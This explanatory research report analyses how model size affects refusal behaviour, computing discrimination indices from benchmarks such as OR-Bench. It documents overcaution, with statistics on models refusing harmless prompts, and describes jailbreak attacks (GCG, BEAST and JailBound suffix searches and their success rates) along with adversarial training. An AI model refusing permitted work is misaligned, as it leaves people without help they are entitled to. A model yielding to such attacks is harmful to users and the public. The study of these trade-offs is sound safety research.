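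Specialised prompts can also reveal differences that general benchmarks miss. *RefusalBench* (2026) used prompts about biological research, a third of them benign. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the whole set, compared with 80.6% for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Opus refused 91.7% of the benign prompts, so its high overall rate did not come only from the riskier ones.

With commercial models, some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Jordan found that Anthropic's filter stopped 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself refused another 6.2%. The smaller Haiku 4.5 had no filter blocks in the same study. Counting both kinds of refusal together would therefore overstate how often the larger model itself refuses.

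## Measuring both errors on the same models

On OR-Bench, Llama 3 70B refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama 3 8B, but it also refused fewer harmful ones. The larger model may be more permissive without being any better at telling the two apart. In signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, separately from how readily it refuses. When d′ is calculated from published refusal rates, whether larger models distinguish them better depends on the family.

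### From two refusal rates to one index

The index is calculated from two refusal rates:

d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one. The point z(p) has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

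If a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, the centre of the suspicion scores for harmful requests lies one standard deviation above its refusal threshold, and the centre for harmless requests lies one standard deviation below. The distance between the two centres is d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2. A model that refuses both kinds of request equally often has a d′ of zero.

The same two rates also locate the threshold:

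c = −½ × [z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) + z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)]

This is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the centres, and it rises as the model becomes more permissive.

Both formulas assume that the two sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. The method comes from research on human perception, and it does not always separate the two quantities cleanly in language models. For example, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, would move only the threshold, and found that it changed both quantities.

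### Five families on OR-Bench

Besides its harmless prompts, OR-Bench has about 600 harmful ones. Cui and colleagues took these from the rewritten prompts that their judges had rejected as unsafe, so many are close to the borderline. Llama 3 70B complied with 21.3% of them, compared with 3.3% of the blunter requests in AdvBench. OR-Bench's harmful prompts are all direct requests, so the results below show how well models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts when both are plainly worded, and do not measure jailbreak robustness.

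The table gives d′ and c for five families released in 2024, calculated here from the published rates. The last column uses the full set of 80,000 harmless prompts instead of the hard subset.

| Family and sizes | Harmful prompts accepted (%) | Hard harmless prompts refused (%) | d′ | c | d′, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: 8B, 70B | 5.0, 21.3 | 69.3, 37.7 | 1.1, 1.1 | −1.1, −0.2 | 3.1, 2.8 |
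| Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | 9.0, 30.0, 21.0 | 31.0, 3.0, 6.0 | 1.8, 2.4, 2.4 | −0.4, 0.7, 0.4 | – |
| Gemma 2: 9B, 27B | 2.0, 3.0 | 80.0, 62.0 | 1.2, 1.6 | −1.4, −1.1 | – |
| Qwen 1.5: 7B, 32B, 72B | 15.0, 4.4, 5.6 | 39.2, 50.7, 46.9 | 1.3, 1.7, 1.7 | −0.4, −0.9, −0.8 | 2.7, 3.1, 3.2 |
| Mistral: Small, Medium, Large | 20.3, 22.5, 27.2 | 13.3, 13.9, 9.7 | 1.9, 1.8, 1.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3.0, 2.7, 2.8 |

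Llama 3 8B refused 95.0% of the harmful prompts and 69.3% of the harmless ones, so its d′ is 1.64 − 0.50 = 1.14. The 70B model refused 78.7% and 37.7%, so its d′ is 0.80 + 0.31 = 1.11. The larger model's threshold was higher by 0.8, but it was no better at discriminating between harmful and harmless prompts. If the 8B model's threshold were raised until it refused only 37.7% of the harmless prompts, the formula predicts that it would refuse about 80% of the harmful ones, close to the 70B model's 78.7%.

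In Llama 3.1 the threshold also rose between 8B and 70B, but here d′ rose as well. The 70B model refused 70% of harmful prompts, with a false refusal rate of 3%. At that false refusal rate, the 8B model would be expected to refuse only 48% of harmful prompts. The 405B model had a lower threshold than the 70B model and about the same d′.

Gemma 2 27B also separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the 9B. In Qwen 1.5, this ability improved from 7B to 32B but no further. The two larger models refused more harmless prompts than the 7B, but they also accepted only about a third as many harmful ones. The Mistral tiers hardly differed.

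Assuming the prompts are independent, the difference between two of these d′ values has a standard error of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The gains in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 1.5 are well above that range, and Gemma 2's is a little over twice its standard error.

Models may accept some "harmful" prompts because of their developers' policies rather than poor judgement. Llama 3 70B complied with 55.7% of the prompts about sex, which developers differ over allowing. The category figures imply that without those prompts, Llama 3's acceptance rate still rises from about 3% at 8B to about 17% at 70B, so the conclusion holds. The gain in Llama 3.1 also remains.

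The way OR-Bench chose its hard subset does not explain the Llama 3 result either. Llama 3 70B's refusals helped determine which prompts were eligible, which could make its discrimination look worse than it is. But on the full set, where no model's refusals influenced the choice of prompts, the 70B model's d′ is lower than the 8B model's.

### When d′ misleads

Rates near 0% or 100% make d′ unstable, because a small change in the rate there changes z a lot. Llama 2 13B complied with only two harmful prompts, and if it had complied with four, its d′ would have fallen by about 0.2. In the Llama 2 family, d′ falls from 1.5 at 7B to 1.0 at 70B on the hard subset but rises from 3.6 to 3.8 on the full set, and neither trend is good evidence about the effect of size.

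A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z, so Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction that adds half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total. Claude 2.1 refused every harmful prompt. With 600 prompts, the correction changes its rate from 100% to 99.92%, which gives a z of 3.1. With 60 prompts, the corrected rate would be 99.2% and z would be 2.4, so the index for a perfect score depends partly on the number of prompts.

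Unequal widths are a more serious problem for comparing sizes. Suppose the scores of harmful prompts are spread 1.5 times as widely as those of harmless ones, which is plausible if some harmful prompts are blatant and others subtle. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation of the harmless scores would then increase d′ by 0.33, even if the model were no better at separating the two kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1's threshold, estimated from its refusals of harmless prompts, rose by 1.4 of these standard deviations between 8B and 70B. That alone would add about 0.46 to d′, most of the observed gain of 0.57. The same effect could account for about half of Gemma 2's gain.

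Qwen 1.5 is better evidence of improved discrimination, because its threshold fell and its d′ rose from 7B to 32B. Without better discrimination, this pattern would require the harmful scores to be less than half as widely spread as the harmless ones.

Checking the assumption requires several thresholds for each model. System prompts can supply these, but in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment the average threshold moved by only 0.25 between prompts that stressed answering and prompts that stressed refusing. That is too small to test whether d′ would stay constant over the much larger changes seen in Llama 3.1. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* adds a check that does not use bell curves. It calculates the change in refusals separately for harmful and harmless requests. If a larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is better whatever the shape of the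 curves. No larger model in the table's five families makes fewer errors of both kinds than a smaller one, though Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 1.5 72B come close to matching their neighbours.

### Newer models on direct requests

Gupta and Tanwisuth report d′ directly for 13 models, averaged over system prompts. They tested the open models on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest. The only two models from the same generation of one family are Gemma 4 12B, with a d′ of 2.82, and Gemma 4 31B, with 3.02.

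These values imply that the probability of a randomly chosen harmful request looking more suspicious to the model than a randomly chosen harmless one is 97.7% for the 12B model and 98.4% for the 31B. The gap in d′ between the two models is about as large as the effect of changing the system prompt. The average d′ over all 13 models was 2.25 under prompts that stressed evidence and 2.46 under prompts that stressed answering. The paper gives no margin of error for individual models, so a small advantage for the larger Gemma is likely but not certain.

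Two other pairs show wider gaps. Llama 3.1 8B has a d′ of 1.79 and Llama 3.3 70B has 2.29, while Qwen 2 7B has 1.82 and Qwen 2.5 72B has 2.35. But in each pair the larger model is also newer, and the newer training could account for the whole difference. DeepSeek's distilled 70B Llama scored 0.98, well below the ordinary 8B Llama, so post-training can outweigh a ninefold difference in size.

### Jailbreaks and harmless prompts together

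Applying the index to jailbreak robustness requires both the attack success rate (ASR) under jailbreaks and the false refusal rate for several sizes of one family, and few studies report both. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) came close in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*. They tested 20 models on PHTest, a new set of harmless prompts, and compared the results with ASRs from HarmBench, running their own tests for models it lacked. No model was clearly best on both measures. They point out that larger models sometimes refuse less because they are less safe, and give Llama 3.1 70B as an example. The ASRs appear only in a chart, and some come from a small set of jailbreak prompts, so d′ cannot be calculated precisely from them.

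An and colleagues labelled 2,069 PHTest prompts as harmless and 1,191 as controversial, meaning that their harmfulness depends on definitions or on what the user intends. A model with good judgement should refuse the controversial prompts more often than the harmless ones, while one that has only become more permissive should refuse fewer of both.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Controversial prompts refused (%) |
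|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 5 |

The larger Claude refused fewer controversial and harmless prompts but still distinguished between them. When the d′ formula is applied with controversial prompts in place of harmful ones, the separation rises slightly, from 0.6 to 0.7. In Llama 3.1 it falls from 0.5 to about zero, because the 70B model refused the two kinds at nearly the same rate. An and colleagues conclude that size reduces refusals less on controversial prompts than on harmless ones, but their Llama 3.1 figures show the opposite.

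That does not make the 70B model worse, since developers may reasonably want a model to answer controversial prompts, and its threshold for refusal may be above nearly all of them. The fall in its false refusals may also be exaggerated, because An and colleagues generated the prompts by searching for text that three small models, including Llama 3 8B, would refuse. This puts small Llama models at a disadvantage, the opposite of the bias in OR-Bench's hard subset.

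*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for current models because it ran the same tests on more than 120 of them. Its jailbreak score averages three tests, which cover role-play and similar manipulation, requests written in code, and prompts rewritten by an attacking model. Its over-refusal score averages results on four sets of harmless prompts. The table treats the two scores as the share of jailbreaks resisted and the share of harmless prompts answered. The last column gives d′ calculated from those shares, which is approximate because each score combines tests of different difficulty.

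| Model | Jailbreaks resisted (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 98.6 | 78.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.8 | 78.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B (3B used per step) | 98.7 | 78.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (10B used per step) | 99.2 | 79.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B (4B used per step) | 72.7 | 82.3 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.6 | 85.3 | 1.7 |

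From 4B to 27B, Qwen3.5's false refusals fall by only about one point. The index rises by 0.4, but nearly all of that comes from jailbreak resistance rising from 98.6% to 99.5%, and small changes this close to 100% have a large effect on z. In Gemma 4, the 31B model is slightly better on both scores, with most of the difference in false refusals. Size therefore made little difference to either error among these models. Deniz and colleagues report that scores rise up to about 4B parameters and then level off, but their score averages nine areas, including factual accuracy and code security, so the early rise may not come from refusals.

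The choice of attack matters much more than size here. *JailBound*, which ran a fresh search against each model, reached an ASR of 52.4% on Qwen3.5 4B and 45.0% on the 27B. Substituting these rates for the ones above would reduce the index from 3.0 to about 0.7 for the 4B model and from 3.4 to about 1.0 for the 27B. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the combined figures are only illustrative. Still, a model that separates harmless prompts from familiar jailbreaks almost perfectly can fail against jailbreaks designed for it.

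### Two surveys that disagree about the trade-off

The rank correlation of 0.89 between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts across OR-Bench's 32 models suggests that developers mostly pay for safety with false refusals. The 2026 audit by Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between false refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models, and concluded that the two errors are independent. (A trade-off would appear as a positive correlation in OR-Bench but a negative one in the audit, because the audit counts compliance rather than refusal.)

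The choice of prompts doesn't explain the difference between the two correlations. Both come from OR-Bench prompts, but Cui and colleagues used the hard subset of harmless prompts and the audit used the full set. Cui and colleagues also published refusal rates on the full set for 20 models. Across those models, the rank correlation between these rates and refusals of harmful prompts works out at 0.88, almost the same as with the hard subset.

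The two studies judged responses differently. In OR-Bench, a model fails on a harmful prompt if it does not refuse. In the audit, it fails only if its answer is actually harmful, so a safe and helpful reply counts as a success. This makes a large difference for models that appear in both. Qwen 1.5 7B failed on 15.0% of the harmful prompts by OR-Bench's measure and 4.3% by the audit's, and Llama 3.1 8B failed on 9.0% and 0.5%. When both axes count refusals, a general tendency to refuse raises both, which helps produce a strong correlation, and judging the content of the answers instead weakens it.

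Al Hasan and Biswas also found that harmful compliance is hard to judge consistently. The correlation between their two judge models was 0.99 for false refusals but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. Random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with anything else. But if we treat these two figures as estimates of reliability, judge error would reduce a true correlation of 0.89 only to about 0.5, so judge error alone cannot explain the audit's result.

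The choice of models accounts for much of the remaining difference between the two studies. OR-Bench covers major commercial and open families, many of them with extensive safety training, while the audit includes several smaller regional models that often make both errors. The most extreme of these, a 7B model from India called Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. No other model in the audit refused more than about 11% of the harmless prompts.

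Recalculating from the 22 rows of the audit's published table gives a correlation of −0.02 with Airavata and −0.38 without it. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is −0.32 with Airavata. With so few models, the margin of error around −0.38 runs from about −0.7 to slightly above zero. But Deniz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a much larger sample, with a correlation of −0.39 between jailbreak robustness and an over-refusal score on which higher values mean fewer false refusals. A moderate trade-off fits all three studies better than a near-perfect one or none.

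These correlations are across models from different developers, so they don't show what happens when one developer makes a model larger. Al Hasan and Biswas use a narrower set of comparisons to examine that.

### Whether a family keeps its character

Al Hasan and Biswas report that refusal behaviour varies less across the generations and sizes of one model family than it does between families. They also report that Llama models avoid harmful answers but make false refusals as a result, that Qwen models refuse little, and that larger models are more precise but keep their family's general approach.

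Most of the evidence compares model generations rather than sizes. The main comparison covers three Llama models of 7B or 8B and three Qwen models of 7B on a test about demographic groups. A statistical test of whether the differences between families were larger than those within them was inconclusive, with p-values of 0.07 for false refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance. Llama's false refusal rate also varied more than the summary suggests. It was 6.6% for Llama 2, 17.1% for Llama 3 and 8.6% for Llama 3.1.

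Only two groups in the audit contain different sizes from the same generation. One is Qwen 2.5, at 7B, 32B and 72B. On OR-Bench's harmful prompts, the 7B model gave about one harmful answer in 655 and the larger two gave none, so the test was too easy to reveal any difference in discrimination. The other group is DeepSeek's distilled models. The 7B model gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the harmful prompts and the 32B model to 15.7%. Their false refusal rates were 0.26% and 0.13%. The larger model did better on both measures, so the conclusion that it was better overall doesn't depend on assuming bell curves. That result may not extend to other prompts, since Wu, Li and colleagues found nearly the same ASRs for these two sizes on HarmBench's direct requests, 40.9% and 40.0%.

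Both distilled models remained far more permissive than the Qwen 2.5 models of the same sizes, which supports the view that post-training sets a family's general approach to refusal. Llama 3.1 is a counterexample because its 8B and 70B models behaved differently on OR-Bench. The 8B model had almost the same refusal threshold as Qwen 1.5 7B, but the 70B model refused fewer harmless prompts and accepted more harmful ones than any of the three Mistral models.

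## Training the same recipe at several sizes

Llama 3.1's 8B and 70B models handled the same prompts quite differently, but outsiders can't tell how much of this came from size and how much from differences in post-training. Controlled training runs can separate the two, though most have used small models or simple tasks. Meta has made such a comparison with larger models but has published few details.

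### Human attackers and four training methods

In an early experiment of this kind, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) built assistants in four ways at each of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and had people attack them. Two of the methods used a preference model, which scores how harmless a response is and was trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

| Method | How the assistant worked | Harmlessness as size increased |
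|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model that saw one example conversation | Flat |
| Prompted | The same model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 responses, and the preference model picked the two least harmful | Flat, but high |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Further training taught the prompted model to write responses that the preference model scored highly | Rose |

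The attackers were 324 US crowdworkers, who tried to make the assistant behave badly in open-ended conversations. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more harmful one. Most combinations of size and method received between about 1,100 and 3,100 attacks. The last column of the table is based on the lowest score that the preference model gave to any response in a conversation. By this measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, and the 52B RLHF model matched the 52B model that used rejection sampling.

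The workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear trend with size for any method. There are reasons to doubt both measures. RLHF trains a model to raise the preference model's score, so a larger model may simply have become better at raising that score. Each assistant also learned from a preference model of its own size, so the 52B assistant may have had a better preference model as well as more parameters. The workers' ratings were noisy, which could have hidden a real trend. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among the four raters was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

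The experiment did not measure false refusals. Ganguli and colleagues note that the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive, so the most robust assistants may also have been among the least helpful. The clearest result is that larger models were more robust under only one of the four training methods, as measured by the preference model's scores.

### Classifiers from 8 million to 12 billion parameters

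Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested ten sizes of the Pythia research models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). To make this feasible, they used the models as classifiers instead of chat models. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of a task. The resulting Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5 models on some of the tasks.

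There were six classification tasks. Two, detecting spam and deciding whether a film review was positive, were standard. Two involved judging which of a pair of conversations showed the more helpful or the more harmless assistant. The last two, checking whether two passwords matched and picking the longer of two words, were artificial.

All the attacks added a short string to the text. The simplest tried random tokens until something worked. The others were GCG, which searches for a suffix, and BEAST, which builds one token by token. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier mislabelled an example it had labelled correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count against its robustness.

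Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were only sometimes more robust. On the film review task, the attack success rate (ASR) of GCG fell from nearly 100% against the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% against the largest. On the spam task, the ASR was higher against the 6.7B model than against one about a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference on the word length task. Among Qwen2.5 models, greater size seemed to help with judging harmlessness but not with spam.

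Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's training data, much of it written by larger models, may have given its small models comparable robustness on easy tasks. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the project, found that random differences in training could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

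### How much extra attack effort buys

A larger model might start out no more robust but still be harder to wear down. To test this, Howe and colleagues measured how the ASR rose as the attacker spent more computation, and fitted a line for each model:

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

Here p is the attack success rate and C is the computation spent on the attack, as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain the model. The slope a measures how much the odds of success rise as C increases. If a is 1, ten times the computation multiplies the odds by ten.

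*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* then fits a second line for how *a* changes with model size. A negative value in the third column of the next table means that extra effort is less effective against larger models. R² is the share of the variation in *a* that size explains. The figures come from the paper's appendix.

| Family and attack | Task | Change in a per tenfold increase in size | R² |
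|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GCG | Film reviews | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Pythia, GCG | Helpfulness | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, GCG | Harmlessness | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, GCG | Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Pythia, GCG | Passwords | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pythia, GCG | Word length | +0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pythia, BEAST | Harmlessness | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| Pythia, BEAST | Spam | +0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, GCG | Harmlessness | +0.11 | 0.04 |
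| Qwen2.5, GCG | Spam | −0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5, BEAST | Harmlessness | −0.24 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5, BEAST | Spam | +0.25 | 0.32 |

As an example of the first row, suppose a is 1 for a model with a billion parameters, so that ten times the computation multiplies the odds of success by 10. For a model ten times larger, a would be 0.58, and the same increase in computation would multiply the odds by 3.8.

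Eight of the twelve values are negative, but size explains more than half of the variation in only two rows. Each Qwen2.5 fit uses four or five models, and on both tasks the sign changes with the attack. The effect of size also varied with the task and the attack among the Pythia models, which had identical pretraining data and the same fine-tuning. Differences in training may therefore not fully explain why surveys of released models disagree in much the same way about the effect of size.

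### Learning from attacks

Most chat models go through safety training, so Howe and colleagues also studied adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself. In each round, they attacked the current version of a classifier and added 200 of the attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples. Up to 800 came from the pool, favoring recent and difficult ones, and the rest were ordinary. They increased the GCG attack from 8 search steps to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped causing mistakes.

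On several tasks, five rounds cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every size. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, and therefore with fewer attacked examples. But they needed more computation per round, and more in total to reach that level. Models that started out more robust kept their lead without increasing it.

Which kind of efficiency matters depends on where the attacks come from. A developer who pays people to write attacks has a limited number of examples, and a larger model learns more from each one. If a program generates the attacks, computation is the main constraint and the larger model's advantage disappears.

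Deployed models also face attacks that were not in their training. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against attack strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings inserted near the end. Large models kept most of their robustness, whereas small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string was at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model.

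Larger models benefited less than small ones when the test attack differed from the one used in training. After training against the random-token attack, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, but larger models improved little. The project's earlier report had found that only the larger models benefited. The training procedure changed between the two reports, and neither isolates the cause of the difference. The evidence that larger models generalise better from safety training is therefore strongest when the new attack is a small variation on a familiar one.

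### Attack and defence budgets

Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders gain more when both use more computation. For each size of Pythia, they estimated how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% attack success rate, and how that amount grows as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. On a log-log plot, a slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles the computation used for training, the attacker must also double theirs to reach the same success rate.

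The slope was below 1 at every size studied. The paper doesn't give exact values, but if the slope were 0.5, an attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much computation each time the defender doubled theirs. An attacker who also doubled their computation would therefore have more than they needed.

For a given amount of training compute, larger models tended to take more compute to attack. If this trend continues at larger sizes, attacks could eventually require more compute than defence. This is an extrapolation, since the classifiers tested had no more than 12 billion parameters.

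Gleave (2024) gave a somewhat different account in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on earlier results from the same project. In those results, the attacker's computation grew in proportion to the defender's, but defence took orders of magnitude more. The later paper's finding on growth is less favourable to defenders. The comparison of total computation depends on how often attackers try, because a developer trains the model once, whereas the attacker's figure covers a single input.

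### From classifiers to refusal in chat

These results apply most directly to the classifiers that companies place around chat models to filter harmful text, because deciding which of two responses is less harmful is close to what such a filter does. They apply less directly to refusal in chat, where an attacker needs a whole harmful answer to get anything useful, not just one flipped label. All the attacks also inserted a string into otherwise unchanged text. Gleave suggested that jailbreaks that persuade a model or give it a persona might work better as models become more capable.

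The experiments provide little evidence about false refusals. Accuracy on ordinary examples stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, so the classifiers did not become robust by giving every text the same label. But accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, and the ordinary examples were not chosen to look suspicious. A chat model could keep its accuracy on such examples and still refuse many of the borderline prompts in XSTest or OR-Bench.

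In their one test of chat models, Howe and colleagues ran GCG on the released versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 14B, using harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The attack success rate fell with each step up in size. They attribute this regular trend to Qwen2.5's safety training, because their classifiers showed a similar pattern after several rounds of adversarial training.

The test counted only requests that a model refused before the attack, which were 55.6% of the requests for the smallest model and 98.1% for the largest. Excluding the requests that the smallest model failed to refuse should have made it look more robust than it was. It still did worse, which makes the advantage of the larger models more convincing.

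*JailBound* also ran its search separately on each model, and its attack success rate in this family was highest at 14B. The starting prompts may explain why this differs from the GCG result, since GCG adds a string to a direct request, while *JailBound* altered prompts already written as attacks.

### Meta's mixes of safety and helpfulness data

Researchers need several versions of each model size, some more cautious than others, to test whether a larger model has a better robustness–helpfulness frontier. Meta trained such versions at 8B and 70B and described the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper on the models released as Llama 3.1.

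Meta varied the proportions of safety and helpfulness data used in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. It trained a version of the model on each mix and measured how often each version's responses to adversarial prompts broke Meta's safety policy (the violation rate). It also measured how often each version wrongly refused borderline prompts, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend (the false refusal rate). A chart plots each mix as a point, with one set of points for each model size.

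The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the 70B model. The 70B model also balanced violations and false refusals better. Meta attributes this to larger models being better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. In this report's terms, the 70B model had better discrimination and a better frontier, at least over the data mixes Meta tried.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two released models, because it doesn't depend on where the developer set each model's threshold or on the bell-curve assumption behind d′. The result agrees with OR-Bench's figures, which imply a higher d′ for Llama 3.1 70B than for the 8B, and makes it less likely that unequal spreads explain all of that gain.

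Meta's text gives no violation rates, false refusal rates or proportions of safety data, so readers can't tell from it how large the advantage was or how many mixes Meta tried. Meta also doesn't say whether it repeated any of the training runs, which would show how much the points vary by chance. The comparison did not include the 405B model.

The prompts are also internal to Meta, which acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce its safety results. Its adversarial prompts ranged from direct requests to sophisticated jailbreaks, and the text does not give separate results for each. The 70B model might therefore do better mostly on direct requests and be no more robust to jailbreaks.

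Meta's finding complicates comparisons that train every size on the same recipe. If a small model needs more safety data to become as safe as a large one, training both on one mix will leave them at different points on their frontiers. If a study then counted only harmful answers, the small model would look worse, partly because the mix suited the large one. Giving each size the mix that suits it would be fairer in one sense, but the training data would then differ between sizes.

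Meta chose the second approach for its own models. It also found that size affected the results of a later stage of post-training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and it used different safety mixes for different sizes in that stage. Outside comparisons of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B therefore reflect differences in safety mix as well as size. The different mixes may be one reason the 70B model was so much more permissive on OR-Bench.

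A larger model that better balances jailbreak resistance against false refusal in chat may still be less safe in other settings. When Meta tested whether its models would run malicious code in a code interpreter, the 405B model complied with 10.4% of the prompts and the 70B model with 3.8%.

### Refusal wording from 2B to 72B

The 2026 study *Refuse without Refusal* is much smaller than Meta's experiment, but its data and results are far more open. It fine-tuned pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, using 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. It used the same settings for every version of the safety data. One version contained only a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Another contained the statement and a reason, and a third contained only the reason.

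The main experiments used models with 7B to 9B parameters, and an appendix adds smaller and larger ones. Together, they allow a comparison of sizes within three families. The false refusal rates in the table combine the harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest. The last column gives compliance with direct harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Model | False refusal, statement only (%) | False refusal, statement and reason (%) | False refusal, reason only (%) | Harmful requests accepted, reason only (%) |
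|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58 | 51 | 31 | 3, 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 | 52 | 32 | 0, 3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60 | 52 | 31 | 1, 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 53 | 29 | 3, 3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43 | 51 | 24 | 2, 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 60 | 35 | 2, 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 48 | 29 | 1, 2 |

Removing the refusal statement from the training examples and keeping the reason lowered the false refusal rate in every model, by 19 to 27 points. Changing the model's size within a family had a smaller effect. The largest was with statement-only data, where the 24-fold increase from Qwen2.5 3B to 72B lowered the rate by 17 points.

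Size still made some difference. Comparing the smallest and largest model in each family under each of the three wordings gives nine pairs. The larger model's false refusal rate was at least 6 points lower in five pairs, 6 points higher in one, and within a point of the smaller model's in the other three. In the five pairs where it was at least 6 points lower, the larger model accepted about as many harmful requests as the smaller one, or fewer. This suggests that the larger model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just less inclined to refuse.

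The exception was Llama 3.1 with statement-only data. The 70B model accepted none of the harmful requests, compared with 2% to 3% for the 8B, but it also refused more harmless ones. On this data, the larger model seems mainly to have become more cautious. Gemma 2 with reason-only data showed a third pattern: the larger model accepted fewer harmful requests than the smaller one and had about the same rate of false refusals.

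The smaller differences are uncertain. With about 550 harmless prompts, the difference between two models has a standard error of almost 3 points, and variation between training runs could add to this. The harmful requests also distinguish the models poorly because they were too easy to refuse, with most acceptance rates below 5%.

Adding safety data raised false refusals more when the data contained only refusal statements than when it contained only reasons. When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the false refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 54% to 82% with statement-only data but stayed at about 35% with reason-only data. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 58% to 81% with statements and from 29% to 44% with reasons. If small models need more safety data, as Meta found, they may also produce more false refusals when that data consists of stock refusals. This is a guess,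 because the study did not vary the amount of data at other model sizes.

The paper's explanation is that stock refusals teach a model to react to alarming words. One experiment tested this by adding the refusal statement only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "steal", Llama 3.1 8B answered 52% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 64% when no examples had a refusal statement. The effect was weaker on most questions with other alarming words.

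*Think Before Refusal* (2025) also used reasons to reduce false refusals, by training models to reflect on a request's safety before answering. Within both the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families, false refusals fell more in the larger models. The paper suggests that larger models reason better and so make better use of the explanations. *Refuse without Refusal* only partly supports this idea. The benefit of removing the refusal statement grew with size in Qwen2.5, from 21 to 24 to 27 points, but shrank from 25 to 19 points in Llama 3.1 and did not change in Gemma 2. However, the methods differ in that only *Think Before Refusal* trains the model to reason before it responds.

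Both papers used far less post-training than a commercial model receives. *Refuse without Refusal* also tested Meta's released version of Llama 3.1 8B the same way and found a false refusal rate of 17%, about half that of its own best 8B model in the table. Its strict judge counted an answer with a disclaimer as a refusal. The effect of wording might be smaller after full post-training, which includes many more examples and several more stages.

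The study reports jailbreak results only for the 7B to 9B models, so its comparison across sizes covers only false refusals and direct requests. It did not test whether a larger model trained on the same data would also resist jailbreaks better. In the 7B to 9B models, reason-only data left robustness about the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance on four jailbreak benchmarks averaged 20%, compared with 21% when the examples also contained a refusal statement.

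## What developers' own product lines show

Unlike most of the controlled training runs, developers' own tests cover models with full commercial safety training, often on very large sets of prompts.

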